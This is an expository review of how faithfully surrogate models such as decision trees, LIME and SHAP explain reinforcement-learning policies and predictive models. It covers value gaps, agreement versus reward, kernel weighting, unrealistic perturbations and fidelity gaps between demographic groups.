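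There are reasonable grounds for leaving the weights out. Lopez-Miguel and colleagues wanted a method that works for policies without Q-values. An evaluator who reports the surrogate's reward has also already measured the total reward it loses through its disagreements, because the value gaps along the surrogate's own path add up to that loss.

The total doesn't show where the loss occurred. The LunarLander tree that earned 45.6% of the reward may have made a few terrible decisions near the ground, or it may have wasted a little fuel at every step. Someone trying to understand or repair the tree would want to know which. The network behind it was a deep Q-network, which already estimates Q-values, so listing the value gap at each disagreement would have taken little extra work.

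### Showing people the states that matter

Q-values can also help choose which states to show people. Nobody can watch a policy in every situation, so someone deciding whether to trust it has to rely on a sample. Huang and colleagues ran two experiments on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online work platform, to test whether people judge a policy better after seeing its critical states.

In one experiment, 72 people assessed policies for playing Pong. Five groups each saw a set of states that the policy supposedly treated as critical. One set was correct, and each of the others contained a deliberate error. A sixth group learned only that the policy won 95% of the time. People who saw the policy take a wrong action in a critical state trusted it much less than people who saw the correct set. Trust did not fall significantly when the set left out an important state or included an unimportant one.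 Omissions are a concern because the policy's own Q-values normally determine which states count as critical. If the policy hasn't learned that a situation is dangerous, the set will omit it, and this experiment suggests that people may not notice.

The other experiment had 60 participants and used two neural networks, each of which steered a simulated car along a highway. One had trained for 10,000 iterations and crashed about once every 700 steps, while the other had trained for 3,000 and crashed about once every 640. Their crash rates were nearly the same, but the less trained network failed in some simple traffic situations that the other handled well.

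Huang and colleagues first asked participants to judge which of a fixed set of traffic situations were critical. Each participant then saw both networks in one of three ways: ten critical states, a selection of random states, or one minute of driving. Afterwards, participants saw the original situations again and said how likely they would be to take over the wheel in each. Those who had seen critical states were significantly more likely to take over from the worse network than from the better one (p = 0.001), while the other two groups showed no significant difference. The critical-states group's trust ratings also favored the better network, but not significantly. With only about 20 people in each group, the experiment could easily have missed a modest effect on trust.

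*HIGHLIGHTS* (Amir and Amir, 2018) summarises an agent's behaviour, partly to help people choose between agents. It ranks states by the difference between the best and worst Q-values, much as VIPER does, and shows people what the agent does in the top-ranked states. In a later experiment with MsPacman agents, people who saw a version of these summaries understood the agents better and were more satisfied with the explanation than people who saw summaries of states the agent was likely to encounter. Adding saliency maps, which highlight the parts of the screen an agent attends to, had mixed results.

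The user study in *ReShap* measured whether people could follow decision trees. Fifty people read a decision tree and worked out which action it would take in four MsPacman states. The study would give the same result whether or not the tree resembled the network.

Comparing two policies may require a different selection of states. Amitai and Amir (2022), in *I Don't Think So*, argue that existing summaries are of limited use for this because they describe each agent separately, and they propose summarising the agents' disagreements instead. Two agents might behave identically in the states that matter most to each, and their summaries would then look the same even if the agents differed elsewhere.

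The same approach could apply to a surrogate and its oracle, since they are also two policies. An evaluator could list the states where they disagree, starting with the largest value gaps. None of the experiments above tested such a list, but it would be easy to produce. For VIPER's Taxi tree, the illegal drop-offs would come first, followed by the wrong turns.

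## Does a surrogate that earns the same reward explain the same policy?

The value gaps along a surrogate's path add up to the reward it loses relative to its oracle, so a surrogate whose gaps total zero earns as much as the oracle. This total measures performance, but it may be a poor measure of how accurately the surrogate describes the oracle's policy, since two policies can earn the same reward by taking different actions.

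### Two equally good routes

Suppose a delivery robot earns a reward of 50 for carrying a parcel across a park, past ten ponds. The path forks around each pond, and both sides are equally long. At each fork the robot can go left, go right or drive into the water, which ends the trip with no reward. The oracle always goes left, and the surrogate always goes right.

At every fork, left and right are both worth 50, so the value gap is zero. The surrogate's total gap is zero, the same as a perfect copy's, even though it picks the wrong side at all ten forks. A gardener who used the surrogate to decide which side of the ponds to keep clear would clear the wrong side every time.

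VIPER would give this surrogate a nonzero penalty, because it trains on an upper bound that treats every mismatch as the worst available action, here driving into the water. Each mismatch therefore counts as 50 − 0 = 50, and the whole trip adds up to 500. But the penalty is nonzero only because of an action that neither policy would take. If a fence kept the robot out of the water, left and right would be the only actions, and VIPER's penalty would also be zero.

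Ties like this are probably common. Gross, Betten and Spieker (2025), in *Translating the Rashomon Effect to Sequential Decision-Making Tasks*, note that when a task has several optimal policies, those policies typically take different actions or visit different states. Near-ties also seem to occur within single networks. According to *The Phenomenon of Policy Churn* (2022), one training update to a deep Q-network playing Atari games typically changes its preferred action in about 10% of states. One update changes the network only slightly, so the network's estimated Q-values for the leading actions in those states were presumably nearly equal.

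In a student project, *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Physics-Aware Policy Distillation*, Al-Tamari and Kadour (2026) trained a decision tree to copy a network that balances a pole on a cart. The tree kept the pole up for the full 1,000 steps in all 50 test episodes. The reward counted only the steps for which the pole stayed up, so the tree earned the same perfect reward as the network. But the network applied a smooth, finely varied force, while the tree switched rapidly between pushing one way and the other, which would wear out a real machine.

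### When the surrogate corrects a mistake

A surrogate can also do better than its oracle. Suppose on another trip the robot must cross a river by a footbridge or a road bridge. The road bridge is worth 50. The footbridge is worth only 42, because the robot sometimes gets stuck on it. The oracle has a fault and takes the footbridge. The surrogate, a small tree, always takes the road bridge.

The value gap is now 42 − 50 = −8. A perfect copy would score zero, so by this measure the surrogate is better than a perfect copy. An auditor reading the tree to find the oracle's faults would see a robot that sensibly takes the road and miss the oracle's mistake.

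Negative gaps can also hide other errors. If the surrogate takes a wrong turn later in the trip and loses 8, its gaps add up to zero. It then earns 42, the same as the oracle, despite two disagreements that matter.

VIPER's bound can't go negative, but its weight shrinks as the oracle's mistake gets worse. With only two bridges, the oracle chooses the worse one, so the weight is 42 − 42 = 0 and the state never enters the training set. The cost-sensitive method compares each action with the best one, so it would assign the oracle's choice a cost of 8 and steer the tree away from it.

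All of this assumes the evaluator knows the true values. An oracle that always picks the action with its highest estimated Q-value must have a higher estimate for the footbridge. If it estimated 51 for the footbridge and 50 for the road, the gap would be +1, a trivial loss. To find the −8, the evaluator would have to estimate the values independently, for example by playing out many trips from the river with each choice.

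Value gaps can add up to a negative total in practice. Qian and colleagues' LunarLander surrogate earned almost twice the network's reward, so its gaps, if measured exactly, would have to add up to a negative number nearly as large in magnitude as the network's reward.

A high-scoring surrogate for an Atari Pong agent could conceal a fault in the agent. *Interpretable Concept Bottlenecks to Align Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2024) describes deep Q-networks that easily beat the computer opponent but can't return the ball when the opponent is hidden. The Pong tree that Bastani and colleagues extracted could not have shown such a fault, because its inputs describe the ball and the player's own paddle but not the opponent's. The tree would have earned the same perfect score whether or not their network had the fault.

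### Adding agreement to the reward

Liu and colleagues object that VIPER's loss favours actions with an advantage and does not explicitly model similarity to the network. This criticism applies better to the exact value gap than to VIPER's bound, which penalises mismatches wherever the oracle's action is better than the worst action. But a small tree can't match the network everywhere, and VIPER's weights push it to give up agreement where the choice of action has little effect on reward.

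Their alternative is Fidelity-Induced Policy Extraction, or FIPE, which subtracts a penalty for disagreement from the reward:

**return − η · (p − q)²**

Here the return is the total reward from that step on, with later rewards counting for less. The network gives an action probability p, the surrogate gives it probability q, and η sets the weight on agreement. If the network gives an action a probability of 0.9, a tree that always picks that action gets a penalty of 0.01η, and a tree that never picks it gets a penalty of 0.81η. The penalty depends only on the probabilities, so it applies even when the disagreement doesn't lower the return.

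In the pond example, the surrogate would lose η at each fork, so it would score worse than a perfect copy. The bridge example is harder because the surrogate scores 50 − η and a perfect copy scores 42, so the copy scores higher under FIPE only if η is greater than 8. With a lower η, the surrogate would still score higher by hiding the mistake.

Liu and colleagues use an approximation to train their trees. They collect data in rounds, as in DAgger, except that a mixture of the network and the current tree plays the game. They keep each new tree only if its combined score over a fixed number of steps is higher than the old one's. To limit testing, they store at most ten policies, rank them in small trials and discard the worst.

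The tests of FIPE used three maps in StarCraft II, a strategy game in which teams of units fight. One map has three marines on each side, another has eight on each side, and the third has two weak units facing a single strong one. On each map, every method was trained from scratch in 10 learning sessions, and the results of 20 episodes per session were averaged. On the two-against-one map, VIPER's rate of successful explanation, which appears to be the share of decisions on which the tree matched the network, dropped to about 40%.

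Most of the results, including the comparison with FIPE on that map, appear only in figures. Liu and colleagues do give numbers for decision trees on the other two maps:

| Method | Agreement, 3 marines | Reward, 3 marines | Agreement, 8 marines | Reward, 8 marines |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DAgger | 71.7% | 17.0 | 76.7% | 11.8 |
| VIPER | 66.0% | 16.9 | 76.5% | 7.3 |
| FIPE | 89.3% | 18.5 | 79.1% | 12.9 |

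FIPE did better on both measures, but this doesn't support the claim that VIPER gains reward by giving up agreement. VIPER earned less reward than either of the other methods on both maps, and with eight marines it won only 0.7% of its games. Liu and colleagues suggest that it discards too many useful samples in complex games. If so, its trees were worse copies, and the experiment didn't test the case in which agreement and reward diverge. When a network plays much better than any tree can, a tree that copies more of its decisions will usually earn more reward too.

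The eight-marine results also show why measuring agreement can't replace measuring reward. Liu and colleagues tried FIPE with a support vector machine, a classifier that assigns actions by drawing boundaries between groups of states. The support vector machine agreed with the network slightly less often than the FIPE tree did (76.9% against 79.1%), but it won 78.8% of its games and the tree won 24.0%.

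### Close copies that perform worse

Eshbaugh found the converse problem in regression, where models predict a number and there is no game to play. A surrogate can be close to a network and still lack what makes the network useful. To measure closeness, Eshbaugh fits a linear formula to the network's outputs and computes a *linearity score*:

**λ = 1 − (average squared difference between formula and network) / (variance of the network's outputs)**

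A score of 1 means the formula reproduces the network exactly, and a score near zero means it does no better than always predicting the network's average output.

On a dataset of medical insurance costs, the linearity score was 0.92, so the formula closely matched the network. But the network accounted for 87% of the variation in the true costs, and the formula for only 67%. A linear model that Eshbaugh fitted directly to the data accounted for 78%. The network's advantage over simple models came from the small part of its behaviour that the formula missed.

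The direction of this result is more believable than its size. If both linear models were least-squares fits on a large sample, an 11-point difference between them would imply that nearly all of the network's error was linear in the inputs. A linear correction would then raise the network from 87% to about 98%. It seems more likely that the small dataset or the fitting procedure exaggerated the difference.

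For Eshbaugh's other real dataset, California house prices, Eshbaugh trained the network only on the middle 80% of the income range, then tested it on the lowest and highest 10% as well. The linearity score was about 0.65 in both the middle and the top range. The formula's typical error was 0.20 higher than the network's in the middle range but 0.09 lower in the top range, where the network's error had risen from 0.52 to 0.93.

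As in the bridge example, the surrogate does better where the model is weak. Here, though, the evaluator measured closeness to the network, and the score didn't reveal this either. Neither reward nor agreement can replace the other, because each misses something.

### Repairing the score

Suppose each of the robot's two trips involves 100 decisions, and the surrogate matches the oracle everywhere except at the ponds or the bridge. The available scores are:

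| Score | Ponds | Bridge |
|---|---|---|
| Sum of value gaps | 0 | −8 |
| Sum of value gaps, ignoring signs | 0 | 8 |
| VIPER's penalty | 500 | 0 |
| Agreement rate | 90% | 99% |

One fix is to add up the absolute values of the gaps. The corrected mistake then counts as a disagreement of 8, and a later wrong turn can't cancel it. The total no longer equals the lost reward, but that is acceptable if the aim is to describe the policy. This doesn't help with the ponds, where the gap is still zero. It also requires true values, because with the oracle's own estimates the bridge would count for only 1.

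The sign of each gap is still worth keeping in a list of individual disagreements, because a negative gap points to a possible fault in the oracle. Lopez-Miguel and colleagues use surrogates to look for such faults. They take rules extracted from a policy, adapt them to related situations, such as mirror images, and use the adapted rules to override the policy's decisions. If the reward goes up, they have found a weakness in the original policy.

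Another repair is to report the agreement rate beside the reward loss. For the ponds, 90% agreement with no loss shows that the surrogate often differs from the oracle in ways that don't affect the reward. It doesn't show that the surrogate is wrong at every fork, because the rate also counts the 90 other decisions. For the bridge, 99% agreement with a loss of −8 shows that the surrogate does better than the oracle somewhere. But if we add the wrong turn that loses 8, the two losses cancel and the report becomes 98% agreement with no loss, which looks like two harmless ties. Ignoring the signs would give a loss of 16 instead, so the two repairs work better together.

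Combining agreement and reward into a single score would hide much of the difference between them. Liu and colleagues also report the average of the two, after rescaling reward to the same range as agreement. If full reward counts as 1, the pond surrogate scores 0.95, and so would a surrogate that matched the oracle on every state tested but earned only 90% of the reward.

Dispoto, Bonetti and Restelli (2025), in *So, Tell Me About Your Policy*, account for both concerns during training. Their method, EXPLAIN, fits a linear policy using one term for the reward at stake and another that penalises differences from the expert's action probabilities equally in every state. They write that they want the linear policy most similar to the expert, with particular attention to its performance, rather than the best linear policy.

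In one experiment, they deliberately created ties between actions by giving a pole-balancing task 100 numbered actions, with about four numbers for most forces. Adding the reward term produced higher and steadier rewards than imitation alone, which they attribute to the term's ability to identify actions with the same expected return. In a version of Mountain Car, a task in which a car rocks back and forth to escape a valley, small errors did little harm and imitation alone was enough.

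If two action numbers produce the same push, policies that differ only in which number they choose behave identically, and an agreement rate that counts this as a disagreement exaggerates the difference between them. If one policy goes left around a pond and the other goes right, their behaviour does differ. The value gap is zero in both cases, so the evaluator has to look at what the actions do to tell the two cases apart.

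### Replacing a policy or describing it

The last reply is that these examples confuse surrogates meant to replace a policy with surrogates meant to describe it. The surrogate that goes right at every pond is a perfect replacement, and the one that takes the road bridge is an improvement, but both are wrong as descriptions. On this view, the exact value gap is the right score for a replacement, and the objection applies only when someone offers the surrogate as an account of the original.

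This fits the two groups' aims. Bastani and colleagues wanted trees they could verify and then run in place of the network. Liu and colleagues wanted to explain the network, and they acknowledge that their surrogates win too rarely to replace it entirely.

The toy Pong game shows how replacing a policy differs from explaining it. The network and a 31-node tree both played perfectly in tests, but a verification tool found that when the ball starts near the edge of the screen, the tree's paddle may oscillate and miss it. Bastani and colleagues added one question at the top of the tree to make it act more safely there, then proved that the repaired tree never loses. This is an excellent result if the tree replaces the network, but the tree would have misled people as a description of the network. The original tree had a fault that the network didn't, and the proof covers only the repaired tree,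 so the network could still have other faults that nobody has found.

Separating description from replacement handles both robot examples, but it doesn't settle which mismatches a description can tolerate. A small tree has to get some decisions wrong, and counting all errors equally isn't neutral for either purpose. Even complete agreement may not be enough. Gross and colleagues trained several networks on the same expert's choices and used a model checker to confirm that some of them behaved identically throughout the task. Those networks still differed in which inputs influenced them most, and combining them could outperform a single network when the environment changed.

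Dispoto and colleagues argue that a simple surrogate should concentrate on the decisions that most affect the return. That is reasonable for someone who wants to know how the robot succeeds. But the gardener needs to know which side of the pond the robot will pass, so a surrogate for the gardener should give the most weight to the forks, even though the choice there doesn't affect the robot's reward.

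## How do LIME and SHAP decide which disagreements count?

In a game, we can use rewards to measure how much a surrogate's mistakes matter, but a model that scores loan applications has no rewards. LIME and SHAP are often used to explain such a model's individual predictions. Both fit a linear formula to the model's outputs on altered copies of the application, and both count some disagreements more than others. LIME gives more weight to copies that resemble the original, and SHAP takes its weights from a set of axioms.

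### Weighting by closeness

LIME is short for Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin introduced it in *Why Should I Trust You?* (2016). For a model f and an input x, LIME makes altered copies of x, for example by deleting random words from a document, and runs each copy z through the model. It then fits a linear formula g with at most K features to the outputs, giving each copy a weight π(z) that shrinks with its distance from x. This weight, known as the proximity kernel, is

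**π(z) = exp(−D(x, z)² / σ²)**

where D is the distance between the copy and the original, and σ is the kernel width. With a width of 1, a copy at distance 1 gets a weight of 0.37 and a copy at distance 2 gets 0.02. LIME then looks for the formula that minimises

**the sum over all copies of π(z) · (f(z) − g(z))², plus Ω(g)**

Ω(g) penalizes complexity. Ribeiro and colleagues set it to infinity for any formula with more than K features, which makes K a hard limit. The rest of the objective is the general disagreement score, with squared error as the distance d and the proximity kernel as the weight w.

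For tables of numbers, LIME's standard software measures distance crudely. It splits each numerical feature into four ranges and checks only whether a copy's value falls in the same range as the original's (Garreau and von Luxburg, 2020, *Looking Deeper into Tabular LIME*). An income just above the original's range therefore counts as equally far away as one ten times higher.

LIME's default width, σ, is three-quarters of the square root of the number of features, so the weights fall fairly slowly with distance. The software divides the squared distance by 2σ² instead of σ², so a copy that differs from the applicant in every feature still gets a weight of 0.41, and a typical copy gets about 0.51. Shrestha, Dubey and Liu (2025) object in *Beyond Linear Surrogates* that a neighbourhood this wide isn't truly local.

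### Weighting by axioms

SHAP (SHapley Additive exPlanations) divides the model's score among the features. The calculation starts from a typical applicant and switches the features to the real applicant's values one at a time. The Shapley value of debt is the change in the score when debt is switched, averaged over every possible order.

There are far too many orders to try them all when a model has many features. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, showed that a weighted linear regression gives the same answer, and called the method Kernel SHAP. Each data point in the regression is a combination in which k of the M features keep the applicant's values and the others take background values. Its squared error gets the weight

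**(M − 1) / (C(M, k) · k · (M − k))**

where C(M, k) is the number of ways to choose k features from M. With four features, the weights are:

| Features kept (k) | Combinations | Weight of each | Total weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 3 / (4 · 1 · 3) = 0.25 | 1 |
| 2 | 6 | 3 / (6 · 2 · 2) = 0.125 | 0.75 |
| 3 | 4 | 3 / (4 · 3 · 1) = 0.25 | 1 |

When k is 0 or 4, the weight is infinite, so the formula must match the model exactly for the typical applicant and for the real one.

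These weights don't measure closeness. A combination that keeps one of the applicant's features counts as much as one that keeps three, whereas LIME would give the second more weight. They follow from three axioms:

- **Local accuracy:** the attributions and the starting score add up to the model's score for the applicant.
- **Missingness:** a feature that is absent from the input gets no credit.
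- **Consistency:** if the model changes so that a feature contributes at least as much as before in every combination, its attribution does not fall.

Lundberg and Lee prove that only Shapley values satisfy all three properties, and that these weights produce those values, which LIME's weights generally don't. The choice of weights matters in practice, since *An unexpected unity among methods for interpreting model predictions* (2016) found that the two kernels divide credit for non-linear effects quite differently.

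A SHAP formula can match the model for both the typical applicant and the applicant being explained, yet be badly wrong for applicants in between. Suppose a lender's model gives a score of 1 to applicants who meet all four of its requirements and 0 to everyone else, and the lender approves scores above 0.5. The typical applicant meets none of the requirements, and the applicant being explained meets all four. The requirements are interchangeable, so each gets an attribution of 0.25. For someone who meets only three, the formula gives 0.75 and the model gives 0. The lender would therefore reject an applicant who misses any one of the four requirements if it used the model's score, but approve them if it used the formula's.

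### A small error that changes a decision

Suppose another lender denies a loan whenever the predicted chance of default exceeds 50%. It has turned down an applicant, who gets a LIME explanation. Two of the altered copies behind that explanation are these:

| | Copy A: more debt | Copy B: credit card paid off |
|---|---|---|
| Model's prediction | 85% | 51% |
| Formula's prediction | 65% | 47% |
| Model's decision | Deny | Deny |
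| Decision the formula implies | Deny | Approve |
| LIME's weight | 0.9 | 0.6 |
| Weighted squared error | 0.036 | 0.00096 |

LIME weights the error on copy A more than 37 times as heavily as the error on copy B, even though the error on copy A misleads nobody about the decision. Because of the error on copy B, an applicant who trusted the formula would pay off the card, apply again and be refused a second time.

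LIME would even prefer a formula that halved the first error and tripled the second, because the combined loss would fall from 0.037 to 0.018. Kernel SHAP has the same blind spot, since it also squares the error in the score, and its weights depend only on how many features a combination keeps. Neither calculation includes what an error would cost. (If the lender also used the score to set interest rates, the error on copy A would matter too, so the costs depend on what the lender does with the score.)

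*Measurable Counterfactual Local Explanations for Any Classifier* (2019) argues that the usual measures of fit can be highly misleading about where a decision would change. If a formula implies that an applicant needs to cut a debt to $8,000, and the model requires $5,000, the explanation is wrong by $3,000, which the average squared error across all the copies wouldn't reveal.

Some variants of LIME focus on the decision boundary, where small errors are most likely to change a decision. One of these, BorderLIME, consistently had higher fidelity than standard LIME in the neural-network tests in *ExpProof* (2025). Focusing on the boundary is a step towards weighting disagreements by their consequences, but it treats every changed decision as equally serious.

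### Measured fidelity and the kernel width

Ribeiro and colleagues first tested LIME on models simple enough to reveal which features they used, and it found over 90% of them. That test doesn't show how close the formula's outputs are to the model's. Shrestha and colleagues measured this on five datasets, using three kinds of model and six kernel widths. The table shows LIME's typical error in the predicted probability (root mean squared error) on their credit dataset:

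| Kernel width | Naive Bayes | Random forest | Neural network |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.033 | 0.092 | 0.032 |
| 1.0 | 0.333 | 0.169 | 0.269 |
| 2.9 (default) | 0.405 | 0.320 | 0.650 |
| 4.0 | 0.487 | 0.445 | 0.876 |

At the default width, LIME's explanations of the neural network were off by more than 0.5. A formula that always gave 50% would never be off by more than that.

The test was partly unfair to LIME. Shrestha and colleagues drew their test points from a ball around each input, whereas LIME draws its copies from the whole range of the data, so its formulas had to extrapolate. Their own method trains on the same kind of points used in the test. LEMON, an earlier method, also samples from a ball but still fits a linear formula, and its errors were 47% lower than LIME's on average. Much of LIME's error therefore seems to come from where it samples. Using a nonlinear formula, as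 the new method does, cut the error by a further 32%.

The low errors at a width of 0.1 are easy to achieve, because a model's output usually changes little within such a small neighbourhood and almost any formula fits it. Poyiadzi and colleagues call the size of the region a surrogate describes its *coverage*, and point out that an accurate surrogate with very little coverage is probably not much use. An applicant who wants to know the effect of paying off a large debt needs a formula that is still accurate after a change that large.

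A narrow width can also leave LIME with almost no weighted data to fit. When *s-LIME* (2022) explained a random forest trained on wine data with a width of 0.1, every coefficient was zero, presumably because nearly all the copies were so far away that their weights were almost zero. Garreau and von Luxburg prove that a coefficient can also cancel to zero at particular widths, so the width setting may make a feature disappear from the explanation.

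LIME's settings also affect whether repeated runs give the same explanation. In *Statistical stability indices for LIME* (2020), repeated runs with badly chosen settings gave totally different explanations of a credit model's prediction for the same customer. With better settings, the main factors in the explanation were the customer's credit bureau score and the number of months with unpaid instalments.

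In the more recent *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations*, Patel (2026) used LIME and Kernel SHAP to explain a random forest's predictions for 120 people. The model predicts from US census data whether someone earns over $50,000. LIME's formula typically accounted for 54.5% of the weighted variation in the model's output across the altered copies, and about a fifth of the explanations accounted for less than half. These figures don't show whether the poor fits fall mainly on one group of people. Kernel SHAP's formula matched the model's score for each person to within rounding error, but as Patel notes, the method guarantees this, so the match isn't evidence of quality.

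More flexible formulas usually fit the model better. *SymTorch*, a 2026 toolkit that searches for short non-linear formulas, consistently beat LIME on eight datasets, although it was tested on only five inputs from each. *Enhancing LIME using Neural Decision Trees* (2026) reports a fidelity of 0.920 for its neural trees, 0.886 for LIME's usual linear formula and 0.562 for an ordinary decision tree on a diabetes dataset. These gains don't show whether the remaining errors change any decisions.

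Some papers define fidelity differently. *A Formal Methodological Framework for Auditing Robustness and Fidelity in Explainable AI* (2026) removes the features that an explanation ranks highest and measures how the prediction changes. For one XGBoost model, the fidelity score stayed at about 0.62 whether the test removed 3 features or 82, and whether SHAP or LIME had ranked them, so it can't help anyone choose between the two methods.

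### Applicants who could not exist

Both methods run the model on inputs that may never occur. Kernel SHAP combines the applicant's values with values from other people, so a 22-year-old may end up with 30 years in the same job. Lundberg and Lee define SHAP using values for the missing features that are likely given the known ones, which would rule this out. But Kernel SHAP usually treats the features as independent because that is much easier to compute.

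Rahnama and Boström (2019), in *A study of data and label shift in the LIME framework*, compared LIME's altered copies of each of 717 newsgroup posts with the most similar real posts. When they used 20 real posts per comparison, the copies differed significantly from the real posts in all 717 cases. The model's predictions for the two sets also differed significantly in 72% of cases, and in all but one when they used 100 real posts. They found the same pattern for images.

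Some difference between the altered copies and real posts is inevitable, because a post with random words missing won't look like a complete post. Larger samples also make small differences easier to detect. But the copies determine the surrogate's formula, so it may be less accurate on realistic inputs because it also has to fit impossible ones. Rahnama and Boström found that in some cases fidelity was lower when the difference was larger, and they suggest using real examples near the input instead of altered copies.

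*Resisting Out-of-Distribution Data Problem in Perturbation of XAI* (2021) proposes keeping the altered copies but multiplying the model's prediction for each one by a score for how realistic it is. A prediction of 0.8 on a copy with a score of 0.5 would become 0.4. The surrogate would then be fitted to predictions the model never made. Multiplying the copy's weight by the score instead would reduce its influence without changing the prediction.

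An evaluator may need unrealistic inputs to find out which features a model uses. In Rudin's example, changing a defendant's race but not the criminal history may produce an unusual defendant, but it exposes the surrogate's reliance on race. An evaluator should give such inputs little weight when estimating how often the surrogate will mislead real applicants. Such inputs also leave LIME and SHAP open to deliberate manipulation, because a model's behaviour on impossible inputs can change an explanation without affecting any real applicant.

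Amoukou and Brunel (2026), in *Regional Explanations*, show that comparison inputs can make an explanation misleading even when the features are independent. Suppose a lender scores people under 30 by income alone and everyone else by debt alone. SHAP can give debt some of the credit for a 25-year-old's score, because some of the combinations it uses replace the applicant's age with that of someone 30 or older. That is reasonable for explaining what would matter if the applicant were someone else, but misleading as an account of what mattered for this applicant.

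### Letting the user choose the changes

Yeh, Hsieh and colleagues (2019), in *On the (In)fidelity and Sensitivity of Explanations*, leave the choice of comparison inputs to the user. They define infidelity as

**the average, over changes I, of (I · φ − (f(x) − f(x − I)))²**

Here φ lists the importance the explanation gives each feature. The first term, I · φ, multiplies each feature's change by its importance and adds the results, which gives the change in output that the explanation predicts. The second term is the actual change in the model's output.

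For example, an explanation might imply that every $1,000 of debt adds 2 percentage points to the predicted chance of default. Paying off $5,000 should then lower that chance by 10 points. If the model's prediction falls by only 4, the error is 6 points and the squared error is 36.

The user decides which changes to include and how often each one occurs. A debt adviser could include paying off debts and asking for a smaller loan, but leave out changes in age. Yeh and colleagues show that several existing methods each give the best explanation for a particular choice of changes. Shapley values, for example, are best when the changes follow SHAP's own weights.

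The way a test changes the input can determine which explanation scores best. When Yeh and colleagues removed square patches from images of handwritten digits, SHAP's infidelity was 1.20, compared with 0.46 for an explanation designed for that test. When they changed the images the way SHAP does, SHAP had the lowest infidelity. *Evaluating Local Explainability Metrics for Machine Learning Models on Tabular Data* (2026) raises a similar concern about another faithfulness score, which may favour some methods because it alters inputs in much the same way they do.

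Yeh and colleagues also tested whether low infidelity helps people. They trained two image classifiers, one that relied on the picture and one that relied on its caption, and asked 16 people to work out from explanations which was which. People were right 88% of the time with the explanation that minimised infidelity, and 47% to 53% of the time, about the rate of guessing, with three other methods. The experiment was small, with 32 answers for each method, and its design favoured the explanation that minimised infidelity. The changes removed the left or right half of the image, which separated the picture from the caption, the same distinction people had to make.

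Infidelity still measures errors in the score. If the formula in the loan example is exact for the original application, the error on copy A is five times the error on copy B, so its square is 25 times as large. The user would have to include copy B 25 times as often for the two to count equally. Infidelity can therefore reflect how much each disagreement matters, but only if the user already knows this and chooses the changes accordingly.

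### The case against cost weights

One objection is that these methods explain a score, and the decision comes from a rule the lender adds afterwards. Suppose the lender raises its cut-off from 50% to 55%. For copy B, the model still predicts 51% and the formula still gives 47%, but both now mean approval, so the error no longer affects the decision. An explanation fitted with cost weights might have to change even though the model hadn't.

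Patel's experiment shows how often SHAP's explanation of a score can change while the decision stays the same. Patel grouped ages into ranges and gave the same model the midpoint of each person's range instead of their exact age. This changed the predicted class for at most 5.8% of people. But for 45% to 94% of people, depending on the ranges, the predicted class stayed the same while SHAP's attribution to age changed by more than rerunning SHAP would normally change it. Most of these changes were small, with medians between 0.1 and 2.2 percentage points. Someone studying the score might still want to know about them, but someone who cared only about the decision could ignore them.

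Cost weights would also break the SHAP axioms. For the lender with four requirements, a formula that adds 1 for each requirement met and subtracts 3 would get every decision right, since it gives 1 to people who meet all four and 0 or less to everyone else. But the four attributions would add up to 4, while the score rises only from 0 to 1, so they would no longer divide up the score as SHAP attributions are meant to.

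An evaluator could avoid this by keeping the infinite weights at both ends and changing only the others. But Lundberg and Lee's proof implies that any attributions other than Shapley values would then violate consistency. For example, a lender could make its model rely more on debt in every combination of features, and the explanation could give debt a smaller attribution.

LIME doesn't have to satisfy axioms as SHAP does, so an evaluator could multiply its proximity weights by costs. But the costly errors are usually near the cut-off, so for an applicant with a 5% predicted chance of default, the resulting formula would mostly describe how the model treats much riskier people.

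These objections apply to fitting an explanation with cost weights, but an evaluator can fit it without them and use costs only for grading. SHAP's attributions for the four requirements divide the score correctly, but a cost-weighted test would show that they are very poor predictors of what happens when someone misses one requirement. Both facts are useful, and an evaluator can establish them without changing the axioms.

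When several LIME-style explanations fit about equally well, an evaluator could also pick the one whose errors would do the least harm. Seppäläinen, Guo and Puolamäki (2025) observe in *EXPLAINREDUCE* that many different local formulas often describe the same prediction with nearly equal fidelity, so this choice would lose almost none.

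## Whose cases does an average fidelity score leave out?

When a model makes decisions about people, its surrogate may make mistakes more often for one group than for another, and an average won't show it. Suppose a lender tests a surrogate on 1,000 applicants, 900 from one group and 100 from another. The surrogate agrees with the model on 95% of all applicants and 97% of the larger group. It therefore makes 50 mistakes, 27 in the larger group and 23 in the smaller one, so it agrees with the model on only 77% of the smaller group.

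In general, if a group makes up a share s of the cases, its agreement rate is

**(A − (1 − s) · M) / s**

where A is the overall rate and M is the rate for everyone else. The smaller the group, the less the average says about it. A surrogate with 95% agreement could be wrong about every member of a group that makes up 5% of applicants.

### Gaps between demographic groups

Balagopalan, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *The Road to Explainability is Paved with Bias*, looked for such gaps in four datasets. They explained two kinds of model, logistic regression and neural networks, and compared how often the explanations matched the model's yes-or-no predictions in each group. For LIME's explanations of the neural networks, they found these gaps, in percentage points:

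| Dataset | Prediction | Groups | Worst group's shortfall from the average | Average difference between groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | Income over $50,000 | Sex | 6.9 | 20.6 |
| LSAC | Passing the bar exam | Race (five groups) | 21.4 | 12.2 |
| MIMIC | Death in intensive care | Sex | 0.8 | 1.4 |
| Recidivism | Reoffending | Race (two groups) | 0.9 | 2.4 |

For logistic regression, no gap in either column exceeded 2.4 points, possibly because a linear formula suits a linear model.

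The Adult figures imply that the explanations were worse for the majority. With two groups, a group's shortfall from the average is the other group's share of the cases times the difference between them. Here the shortfall is 6.9 points and the difference is 20.6, so the better-served group must be about a third of the people. The majority's shortfall is much smaller than the difference between the groups because the majority pulls the average towards its own rate.

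SHAP showed no fidelity gap when it used every feature, because it is then guaranteed to match the model's score for each person. Gaps appeared when it used fewer features, as people often prefer. Surrogates for the whole model also had gaps. On LSAC, a small decision tree's fidelity was 11.5 points lower for the worst-served group than on average. For a model that adds up a separate curve for each feature, the gap was 13.5 points.

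Dai, Upadhyay and colleagues (2022), in *Fairness via Explanation Quality*, tested six explanation methods on data about credit, school performance and reoffending. They slightly altered the features that an explanation ranked as unimportant and measured how much the model's prediction changed. A large change means that some of those features did matter to the prediction. The size of the change differed significantly between groups in 11 of 36 combinations of method, model and dataset, and 7 of the 11 involved neural networks. Chance alone would produce about two significant differences, so some of the gaps are probably real, but the tests don't show which.

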